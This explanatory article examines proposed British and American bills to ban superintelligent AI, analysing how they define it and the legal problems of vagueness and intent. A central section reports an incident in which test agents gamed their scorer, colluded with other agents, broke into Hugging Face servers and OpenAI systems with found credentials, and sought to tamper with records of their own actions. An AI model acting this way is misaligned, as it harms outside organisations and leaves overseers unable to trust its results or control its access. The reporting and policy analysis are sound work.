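# Regulating AI to prevent dangerous superintelligence: what the law would target and who would enforce it

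## Who is calling for regulation and what danger they name

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but several leading AI companies are openly trying to build one, and some of their executives and staff have warned that people might not be able to control it.

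Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, called it the first bill anywhere to prohibit superintelligence, but he is hardly a neutral judge because he runs ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it. It is a private member's bill, which comes from an individual legislator rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has so little time for them, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

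Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. After the November midterm elections, the Senate and House versions were both still in committee (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

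The people calling for regulation of superintelligence do not all fear the same thing, and what a law should forbid depends on which danger it is meant to prevent.

### Frontier models and superintelligence

The bills are mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

A developer starts with a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of a passage of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right prediction slightly more likely. Thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and a scorer (often another piece of software) marks each attempt. The algorithm strengthens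 whatever behaviour earned a high mark. Developers choose what to reward, but they don't write the behaviour line by line, and they find out afterwards what the model has learned.

Companies increasingly run these models as agents. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands or search the internet, and it can work on a job for hours without a person approving each step.

In January 2026, Lord Tarassenko described superintelligence to the House of Lords using a scale from a Google DeepMind paper (Hansard, 2026). Level 1 is an AI system about as able as an unskilled person, and level 5 is one that outperforms every human. The scale also separates narrow AI from general AI. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, already counts as superhuman, but only at that one task. The campaigners want to stop a system that is superhuman at nearly everything, and they do not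 object to AlphaFold.

Tarassenko placed the general systems of the day at level 1, but that rating is now out of date. By December, the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), described frontier models that solve complex, multistep problems expertly and on their own. Researchers disagree about how far these models still are from level 5. Tarassenko contrasted Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence is fairly close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks that it is a long way off and that language models will not lead to it.

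### Three dangers in one phrase

People who talk about "malicious superintelligence" may have any of three dangers in mind.

One danger is misalignment, in which a system has aims that conflict with ours. Lord Strasburger described two routes to disaster in the same Lords debate. In the first, an intelligence explosion, an AI system designs a better successor, which does the same, until people can no longer intervene in time. In the second, a system learns that resources, influence and protection from shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, so it acquires them. Strasburger defined misaligned systems as ones whose goals "have been changed". Researchers' usual worry is broader, since training could also instil the wrong goals from the start.

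Malicious use is a different problem because a person intends the harm. A terrorist might use a capable model to design a pathogen, or a small group might use superintelligence to make its own power permanent. Even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in this case, because it would carry out these people's instructions.

An AI system can also cause harm without ill will on anyone's part. It may do damage while pursuing the task that people gave it, because the damage helps with the task or because nothing in its training discouraged it. Researchers call the simplest form of this "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way that the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an old example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the race.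 In July 2026 the same tendency led a system to do something that would have been a serious crime if a person had done it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Over several days in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, the same day that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between them, took no payment, and agreed that OpenAI could redact confidential details.

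In the spring, OpenAI was training several research models inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep each agent off the internet and away from other agents. But the agents could fetch software from a shared store. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking the others for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent found a way to reach the internet through the store. Heavy agent traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the company restarted its tests. One internal team had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who dealt with the July crash did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

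The test that OpenAI restarted, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, the agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran it with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible. On 8 July a stuck agent set up a new message board in the rebuilt store and asked for help. Roughly 1,200 agents joined the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the unsolved 198.

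Judging by their written reasoning, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent got its flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents reasoned that the site might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. None of this was necessary to pass, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their flags.

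The agents' transcripts strongly suggest that they knew they were cheating. One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and carried on. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined because it would help the shared cheating project and because they tended to help their "peers". In late July, a month before the transcripts came out, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not even have regarded the work as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may still be right about the motive, since an agent can do something it has described as off limits without wanting to do damage.

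The attack is mostly a case of harm without ill will, but some details are closer to misalignment. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own task to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others agreed to ruin their own test runs as experiments to benefit the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, though in the cases the researchers saw, the agents targeted the automated scorer and never a human overseer. OpenAI traces much of this to training. Complex cheating became more common during one of the main model's training runs, and the scoring reinforced it.

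The attack is weaker evidence about superintelligence than the summer's headlines implied. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models. Its agents got in each other's way and misjudged the scorer. Neither account shows a system with a lasting goal of its own that it would defend against its developer. Ordinary security failings also played a part. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs.

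OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, eleven days after the new message board appeared. By then the attack on Hugging Face had died down, chiefly because many of the test runs had ended and the agents had found little they could use. Some had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. One of the outside investigators wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it might be the last such warning. That prediction is a guess, but the incident did show that hundreds of agents can carry out a serious attack that no human ordered, at a level of ability well short of superintelligence.

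### Why malice is the wrong test

If a legislature made it a crime to build or run a malicious AI system, a prosecutor would have to show malice. The law would cover the terrorist with a pathogen, and perhaps a system that schemed against people. It would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI meant to attack the company and the agents were trying to pass a test.

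It would also require courts to establish why an AI system did something. In July, investigators could work out why the agents acted as they did because the agents wrote out their reasoning and OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that the reasons behind the models' behaviour are getting harder to understand.

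Both September bills apply regardless of motive. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by what a system can do. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, would prohibit developing or operating such a system, whatever the owner's purpose. A rule based on ability will also stop systems that would never have hurt anyone, and its supporters have to argue that this loss is justified.

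Campaigners often cite the Hugging Face attack, but a law that banned only superintelligence might well not have covered the agents involved. Sanders and Casar partly address this gap by also targeting specific abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command.

### The calls since 2023

An early call for federal licensing of powerful AI came from the industry itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Loss of control was already among the dangers he raised, since one test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He wanted to build such models under supervision and did not ask for a ban.

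Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led that hearing. In September 2025 Hawley, with Blumenthal's support, introduced a US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill-tracking site Legisletter, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

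A month later, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute brought the demand for prohibition to a wide public with an open letter. The letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public consents. Over 800 prominent people signed, among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field. Miotti emphasises the signatories' political range. They included Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Agreement that broad is easier to get for a short statement than for a bill. The letter also set conditions for lifting the ban, whereas Sanders and Casar want a permanent one.

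Sobel also signed. In December 2025, he argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that AI developers do not know how to control systems smarter than themselves, and that Britain should make it illegal to pursue such systems. He fears loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Before the September bill, he proposed an amendment, presented in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that also described superintelligence by its power to escape oversight and compromise national security. The House of Lords Library quotes a similar, earlier warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

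On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government what plans it had for an international moratorium. He cited the fear of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that individuals could make biological weapons. He also cited the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests models, on the possibility that unintended behaviour could end in an irreversible loss of control. He answered those who thought a treaty hopeless by pointing out that states had agreed on nuclear reductions in the 1980s and on a chemical weapons ban in the 1990s. He also recalled that a British committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos when embryos survived for only two days in the laboratory, which shows that lawmakers can settle a limit before the technology reaches it.

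Other peers in the Hansard record shared his worry but saw obstacles to a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones agreed that control was the key issue but saw no chance of a moratorium while Donald Trump was president. Tarassenko thought that nobody could enforce one. He instead supported a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and asked the government to consult on regulating general AI, including the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to let the AI Security Institute test their models. Strasburger, who had listed misuse by states and companies as dangers alongside misalignment, accepted that a moratorium would be even harder to enforce than to agree on, but still called it "our only hope".

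Des Browne, a former defence secretary, uses the language of arms control to argue for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He expects superintelligence to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, which would make it a threat actor in its own right, whereas a nuclear weapon is an instrument that can do none of these things. The danger he describes is misalignment, or something close to it. He draws a comparison with the physicists who feared in the 1940s that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and who calculated that the risk was negligible before they went ahead. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and Browne takes that as a reason to stop. A sceptic could reply that being unable to calculate the risk makes his own predictions just as uncertain.

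Support in Parliament grew over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 British lawmakers had backed a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a security threat by the end of July. According to Sobel, who joined them, the coalition asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which falls short of a ban. Miotti puts the number who publicly urged the prime minister to adopt the ban at a little over 70. Nearly all of this involved ControlAI, which ran the campaign, drafted Sobel's bill and supported Hunt, who thanked it in his speech. It has also given its own draft bill to congressional offices in both American parties.

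In the United States, Sanders first sought to stop the construction of new data centres. In March 2026 he introduced the US Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would block them until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The July attack gave him a more direct argument. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office quoted the agents' messages at length, including "We should obey collective". Sanders mainly fears machines that act independently of human control. Casar named both superintelligence in the hands of "the wrong humans" and "rogue AI" as dangers, in a release that the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

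Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, and they too differ on how great the danger is. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), quoted two supporters of a ban, an OpenAI researcher who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and a Google DeepMind engineer who considers catastrophe the most likely outcome.

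Not everyone in Congress wants to go that far. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards body publish guidelines for deploying agents safely, which Common Dreams noted would be voluntary. Trump has resisted binding federal rules, and in September he and six technology executives instead signed a voluntary accord on safety audits. In early December, AP found several more bills and drafts circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, but no consensus on what a final law should contain. In AP's September poll with NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though this doesn't show that as many would support any particular bill.

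| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency | Sam Altman, in Senate testimony | May 2023 | No such agency exists | Licences for models above a set level of capability |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sen. Hawley, with Sen. Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Not passed; went to the Senate Commerce Committee | Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced AI |
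| Open letter on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute and signatories | October 2025 | No legal force | Ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public consent |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Sen. Sanders | 25 March 2026 | Not passed; went to the Senate Commerce Committee | No new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler | 3 September 2026 | Not passed | Voluntary federal guidelines for deploying AI agents |
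| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Alex Sobel MP; ControlAI drafted it | 8 September 2026 | Private member's bill, not passed | Ban on developing, deploying or operating superintelligence |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | 23 September 2026 | In committee in both chambers | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI until a new department sets rules |
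| White House accord | President Trump and six technology executives | September 2026 | Signed; voluntary | Internal and external auditors to assess safety |

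## Defining superintelligence in law

A criminal ban on superintelligence needs a definition that developers can apply before they start work. Legislators have tried two approaches. One covers AI systems that outperform people, and the other covers systems that could defeat a government. Sanders and Casar use both, so a system that met either definition would be illegal.

### Comparing AI with people

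Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act sets the more demanding test. A system counts as superintelligence only if it has all three of the following features, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. It must be able to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals. It must match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It must also have the potential to change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill does not ban superintelligence, so nobody would go to prison for misjudging whether a system meets this definition.

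Sanders and Casar appear to have borrowed some of this language without most of the conditions. In their summary of 3 September, they defined superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This half of their definition does not require the system to work alone for long periods or be able to escape control.

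Most people had only the summary to go on because, as Axios noted at the time, the sponsors had not released the full text. When the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, they described something narrower. Their release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". AP received the bill before other news organisations, and its account in the Los Angeles Times also uses "exceeds". The sponsors had not been consistent about this. Sanders's office wrote of systems that "surpass human intelligence" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*.

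Dropping the word "match" narrows the ban considerably. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained that people generally use "superintelligence" for a theoretical AI that goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that match people would have covered AGI too, and a company could have broken the law with a system about as able as its own staff. "Most domains" is also harder to meet than "a broad range", because a system could beat people at fifty kinds of work and still lose to them at most others.

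The release also leaves out the phrase about easy modification. A release only summarizes a bill, but the phrase would matter in court because, without it, a developer could stop just short of the limit and let its customers modify the system to pass it.

Neither version specifies which people the system has to outperform. On the Google DeepMind scale that Tarassenko cited in the Lords, a system reaches level 2 if it performs as well as the median skilled adult, level 3 at the 90th percentile, level 4 at the 99th, and level 5 only if it outperforms everyone. "Exceeds human cognitive performance" could describe any of these levels. A prosecutor would presumably argue for level 2 and a developer for level 5, and it might take years of progress to get from one to the other.

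It is also unclear how a court would count domains, since medicine could be one domain or many. Speed complicates the definition too, because a system might write legal advice no better than an average solicitor's but finish it in seconds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats a mind that does everything a human can do, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence. Congress might or might not mean to include such a mind.

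### Power to defeat the state

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft of the British bill defines superintelligence without comparing AI with people. An AI system meets the definition if it can do serious harm to British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A prosecutor would have to prove both that the system can do such harm and that this ability comes from its power over the authorities, but would not have to prove that the system does well in exams or is good at many things.

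This is much closer to what the campaigners fear, but the five verbs differ greatly in strength. A burglar who avoids arrest has circumvented the police, but very few things could neutralise the British army. The draft also doesn't specify whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or just one. If evading a single police force is enough, only the "serious damage" requirement would keep very good hacking software outside the definition. Software that directs a swarm of armed drones might also qualify because it could neutralise soldiers, and the draft doesn't exempt the state's own systems.

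Sobel's earlier "kill switch" amendment, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would let a minister shut down data centres as a last resort in an emergency. ControlAI says more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Its shorter definition of superintelligence is AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight "and upend international stability". This is harder to satisfy than section 3 because a system would need all three abilities. "Autonomously" may exclude a system that obeys a terrorist or would-be dictator, although that system could be just as dangerous. But the amendment needs less precision than a criminal ban, because a minister deciding whether to switch off a data centre can act on evidence about a system that already exists.

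The second half of the Sanders-Casar definition is similar but sets the threshold at harm to humanity as a whole. On 3 September it covered systems able to plan and carry out humanity's "disempowerment", for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". By 23 September the sponsors had added the destruction of humanity and removed "undermining". Removing it was sensible, because politicians often accuse newspapers and foreign propagandists of undermining governments. The later release does not mention planning, but the requirement has probably survived, because it appears in AP's account and in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, which was written after the bill had gone to committee.

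The definition is still ambiguous because the sponsors treat overthrowing the federal government as a way of disempowering humanity, though most people live outside the United States. The law could be read to ban any system that could overthrow the federal government, or only one that could also subdue the rest of the world. A defendant would certainly argue for the narrower reading.

### Four cases

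If the law aims to stop AI that could overpower human control, a definition fails when it covers a system that could not do so or misses one that could. Four cases show where these definitions fail.

The simplest case is a narrow system that beats every expert at one task. None of the definitions covers AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system, because it is superhuman in only one domain and threatens no government. The result is less certain for a system that is superhuman only at breaking into computers. The comparative definitions would still exclude it, but a prosecutor could argue under section 3 that it can damage national security by circumventing the intelligence services.

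GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, the day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and afterwards solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Very few mathematicians could do nearly as well across so many specialities.

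GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software around the model. The test requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

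Astra would probably have met the 3 September definition, because that definition uses the terms "match or exceed" and "broad range". A prosecutor who had only a weak score to point to could rely on the phrase about easy modification, since a change of surrounding software raised one result from 62.7% to 99.9%. It is much less certain that Astra would meet the 23 September definition, because high marks in mathematics and coding do not establish superiority across most domains, and nobody has agreed on a list of domains to test. Hawley's definition probably excludes Astra because of its autonomy condition. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention.

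Tests of ability to defeat the state also give a mixed answer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for by tampering with software that other organisations rely on. These results don't suggest that Astra could overthrow a government. But a prosecutor would have an arguable case under section 3 based on the word "circumvent", and many people who want a ban would welcome that result.

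Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI in use today has the traits their bill would ban. Sanders and Casar did write in their 23 September release that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. But those abilities resemble the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the bill restricts separately, so the objection is stronger against that part of the bill than against its definition of superintelligence.

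The third case is a large group of agents working together. The roughly 1,200 agents in the July attack got in one another's way and were far from able to overpower a government. A better-organised group might do things that no single member could, which Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. The definitions all refer to an AI or an AI system, and none mentions groups. The British draft describes an AI system only as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A court could treat agents that share a message board as one system, but a developer could reply that they were separate programs, perhaps running on different models, and that nobody had designed the combination. Drafters could close this gap by adding a sentence that treats agents acting together as one system.

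The last case is a hypothetical system that could overpower a government through hacking and manipulation but is unremarkable at most other work. The laws exist to prevent such a system, yet definitions that compare AI with people would not cover it, except perhaps the loosest of them. Section 3 would cover it, and so would the second half of the Sanders-Casar definition on its wider reading.

| Definition | Superhuman at one task | GPT-6 Astra | Large group of cooperating agents | System that could overpower a government but is ordinary at most work |
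|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | Not covered | Probably not covered | May escape: no rule on groups | **Escapes** |
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September, comparison with people | Not covered | **Probably covered, wrongly** | May escape as a group, though each agent might qualify alone | May escape |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September, comparison with people | Not covered | Disputed; wrongly covered if a court accepts a low bar | May escape: no rule on groups | **Escapes** |
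| Sanders-Casar, 23 September, power to destroy or disempower humanity | Not covered | Not covered | May escape even if the group is strong enough | Covered, unless the system must threaten all of humanity |
| British bill, section 3 | AlphaFold not covered; **a hacking system may be, wrongly** | Arguable; wrongly covered if "circumvent" is enough | May escape even if the group is strong enough | Covered |
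| British kill-switch amendment | Not covered | Probably not covered | May escape even if the group is strong enough | Covered if it acts autonomously and threatens international stability; **may escape if a person directs it** |

### A ban on building something that nobody can test yet

All these definitions depend on what a system can do, which a developer can confirm only after building it. But the bans also cover the building itself. A company might therefore spend months training a model it believed was legal, then discover from the final tests that it had committed a crime.

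Better forecasting would help only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation and data. But the curve can't be used to predict when a model will learn a particular skill, such as getting around a security system. In spring 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. In March, someone could easily have predicted in good faith that the next generation would not pass a limit of 50%.

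The embryo rule that Hunt recalled in the Lords avoids this difficulty because a laboratory can count the days and know how close it is to the 14-day limit. No equivalent measure exists for superintelligence, which is one reason drafters use stand-ins such as the amount of computing power used in training.

Testing may not settle the matter even after training. Evaluators can't let a system try to overthrow a government to find out whether it can, so they have to rely on simulations and tests of narrower skills. In the July attack, the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. A system capable enough to be illegal might do the same, perhaps by hiding what it can do. Test results also depend on the tools the model can use, as Astra's two scores show, so a model that passes in the laboratory could exceed the legal limit when a customer gives it better software.

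Sanders and Casar seem to accept that their ban might fail in this way, because under their summary the new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence. ControlAI tries to act earlier, and section 7 of its draft makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities "designed to develop" superintelligence. A prosecutor could bring a case before a system was finished, or after a project had failed. This would allow early action against people who mean to build superintelligence, but for anyone else a court would have to judge how likely the project was to produce a kind of system that has never existed.

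### Fair notice

Fair notice is the principle that the state should punish people only under rules they could have understood beforehand. It matters here because Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years, and the British draft allows life sentences.

American courts enforce the principle through the vagueness doctrine, based on the constitutional guarantee of due process. A criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers had to guess what the law required, because wages varied and the locality could have been a town or a county. The phrases "human cognitive performance"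 and "most domains" are open to much the same objection.

The half of the Sanders-Casar definition that compares AI with people is easier to attack in court as vague than the half about overthrowing the federal government. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court held that a law is vague when nobody can tell what fact the prosecution has to prove, not when a clear fact is hard to prove. Most people understand what it means for a system to be able to overthrow the government, even though that ability is extremely hard to prove. It is unclear what it means for a system to exceed human performance across most domains, because the answer depends on which people and domains are chosen.

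*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests that bans on development are also more open to vagueness challenges than bans on use. The Court struck down, as too vague, part of a sentencing law that made judges estimate how risky a crime was in an imagined typical case. It did not object generally to standards such as "substantial risk" when courts apply them to what a defendant actually did. Experts could examine the actual system in a trial over the release of a superintelligence, but if the project were unfinished, they might have to argue about a system that did not yet exist.

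Even so, a court would not necessarily strike down the whole ban. As Justice Holmes observed in *Nash v. United States* (1913), the law often punishes people who misjudge a question of degree. A defendant whose conduct a law clearly covers generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the law would be unclear when applied to someone else. A company that announced a plan to build AI that outperforms every human at every intellectual task would struggle to claim that it had no warning, though a company training the next Astra would have a much better argument.

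British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, but it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. Article 7 of the Convention requires criminal offences to be reasonably foreseeable, and the Strasbourg court has been fairly demanding of businesses on this point. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it upheld a supermarket manager's conviction under a disputed definition of "medicinal product", partly because people in a trade can be expected to take legal advice. AI companies can afford lawyers, but those lawyers would have little on which to base their advice.

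### Intent, recklessness and delegated rules

Drafters could reply that honest mistakes would not be crimes, because a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court upheld a local rule on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and observed that a requirement of knowledge can make a law less vague. Such a requirement could do the same for the British phrase "designed to develop".

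A ban based on intent works well against a company that says it is building superintelligence, but less well against one that calls the same project an automated scientist. Such a developer would admit that it wanted a very capable system and deny that it wanted one able to defeat the police. Under the British draft, it is no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits or was a sideline to other research. The prosecution would still have to prove that the defendant was aiming at something within section 3, and proof of intent doesn't make the boundary of section 3 any clearer.

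American law on novel drugs is the nearest precedent. Chemists used to change a molecule slightly and sell a drug that was not yet on the banned list, so in 1986 Congress also covered substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a seller knew either that the substance was illegal or what features made it so, and noted that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness. The precedent helps the drafters of an AI ban, but it relies on comparing a new drug with a banned one, and there is no existing superintelligence to compare with Astra's successor.

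Recklessness covers developers who do not want superintelligence but risk creating it. Tom's Guide reports that the American bill would apply its prison terms to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who recklessly violate the law. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk. A manager who carried on after reading an alarming test report would risk conviction, but honestly seeing no danger would be a defence.

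The British version is stricter. Under section 8 of the draft, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and the person either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. A person can therefore be reckless without being aware of the risk. The House of Lords moved away from a similar test in *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys who started a fire without realising how far it would spread, and held that recklessness in criminal damage requires awareness of the risk. Parliament could choose otherwise for AI, and there is a case for doing so, since a company shouldn't benefit from refusing to consider the risk.

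It is less clear what a reasonable AI researcher would think, because Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely. A laboratory run by someone with LeCun's doubts about language models could consider the risk carefully and dismiss it. The draft addresses this by presuming a substantial risk if the work materially improved one of several listed skills, such as hacking. Many cases would therefore be decided on those skills, without applying the definition of superintelligence. That would make the law easier to apply, but a person could face a life sentence for superintelligence offences without anyone showing that the project was close to producing superintelligence.

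Section 22 gives individuals a narrow defence. They must show that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Because the draft joins these conditions with "and", an engineer who meant no harm and took every precaution might still fail if a court decided that the danger should have been obvious.

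The most promising reply is to let a regulator fill in the details. Congress already does this for drugs, and in *Touby v. United States* (1991) the Supreme Court allowed the attorney general to ban a new drug temporarily, with criminal penalties, because Congress had set conditions for such bans. An AI regulator could publish a list of tests, name the people whose scores count as the human standard, and update both every few months. Roll Call reported that the Sanders-Casar bill would also require firms to submit plans before development, which could let them find out whether a planned system would be allowed before spending money on it.

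Section 13 of ControlAI's draft requires the home secretary to prescribe precautions for developers, and it allows thresholds and test methods that count as evidence of a dangerous improvement. A company that ignored the precautions would know it was breaking the law. But the thresholds are expressly not conclusive, so a company that stayed below them could still be prosecuted. Ministers can add to the lists of restricted resources, skills and research aims, but section 3 gives them no power to clarify what superintelligence is. A power to issue binding advance rulings would remove much of this uncertainty, but it would also move the most important decision in the law, what counts as superintelligence, from Parliament to a minister.

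### "Super" in place of "artificial"

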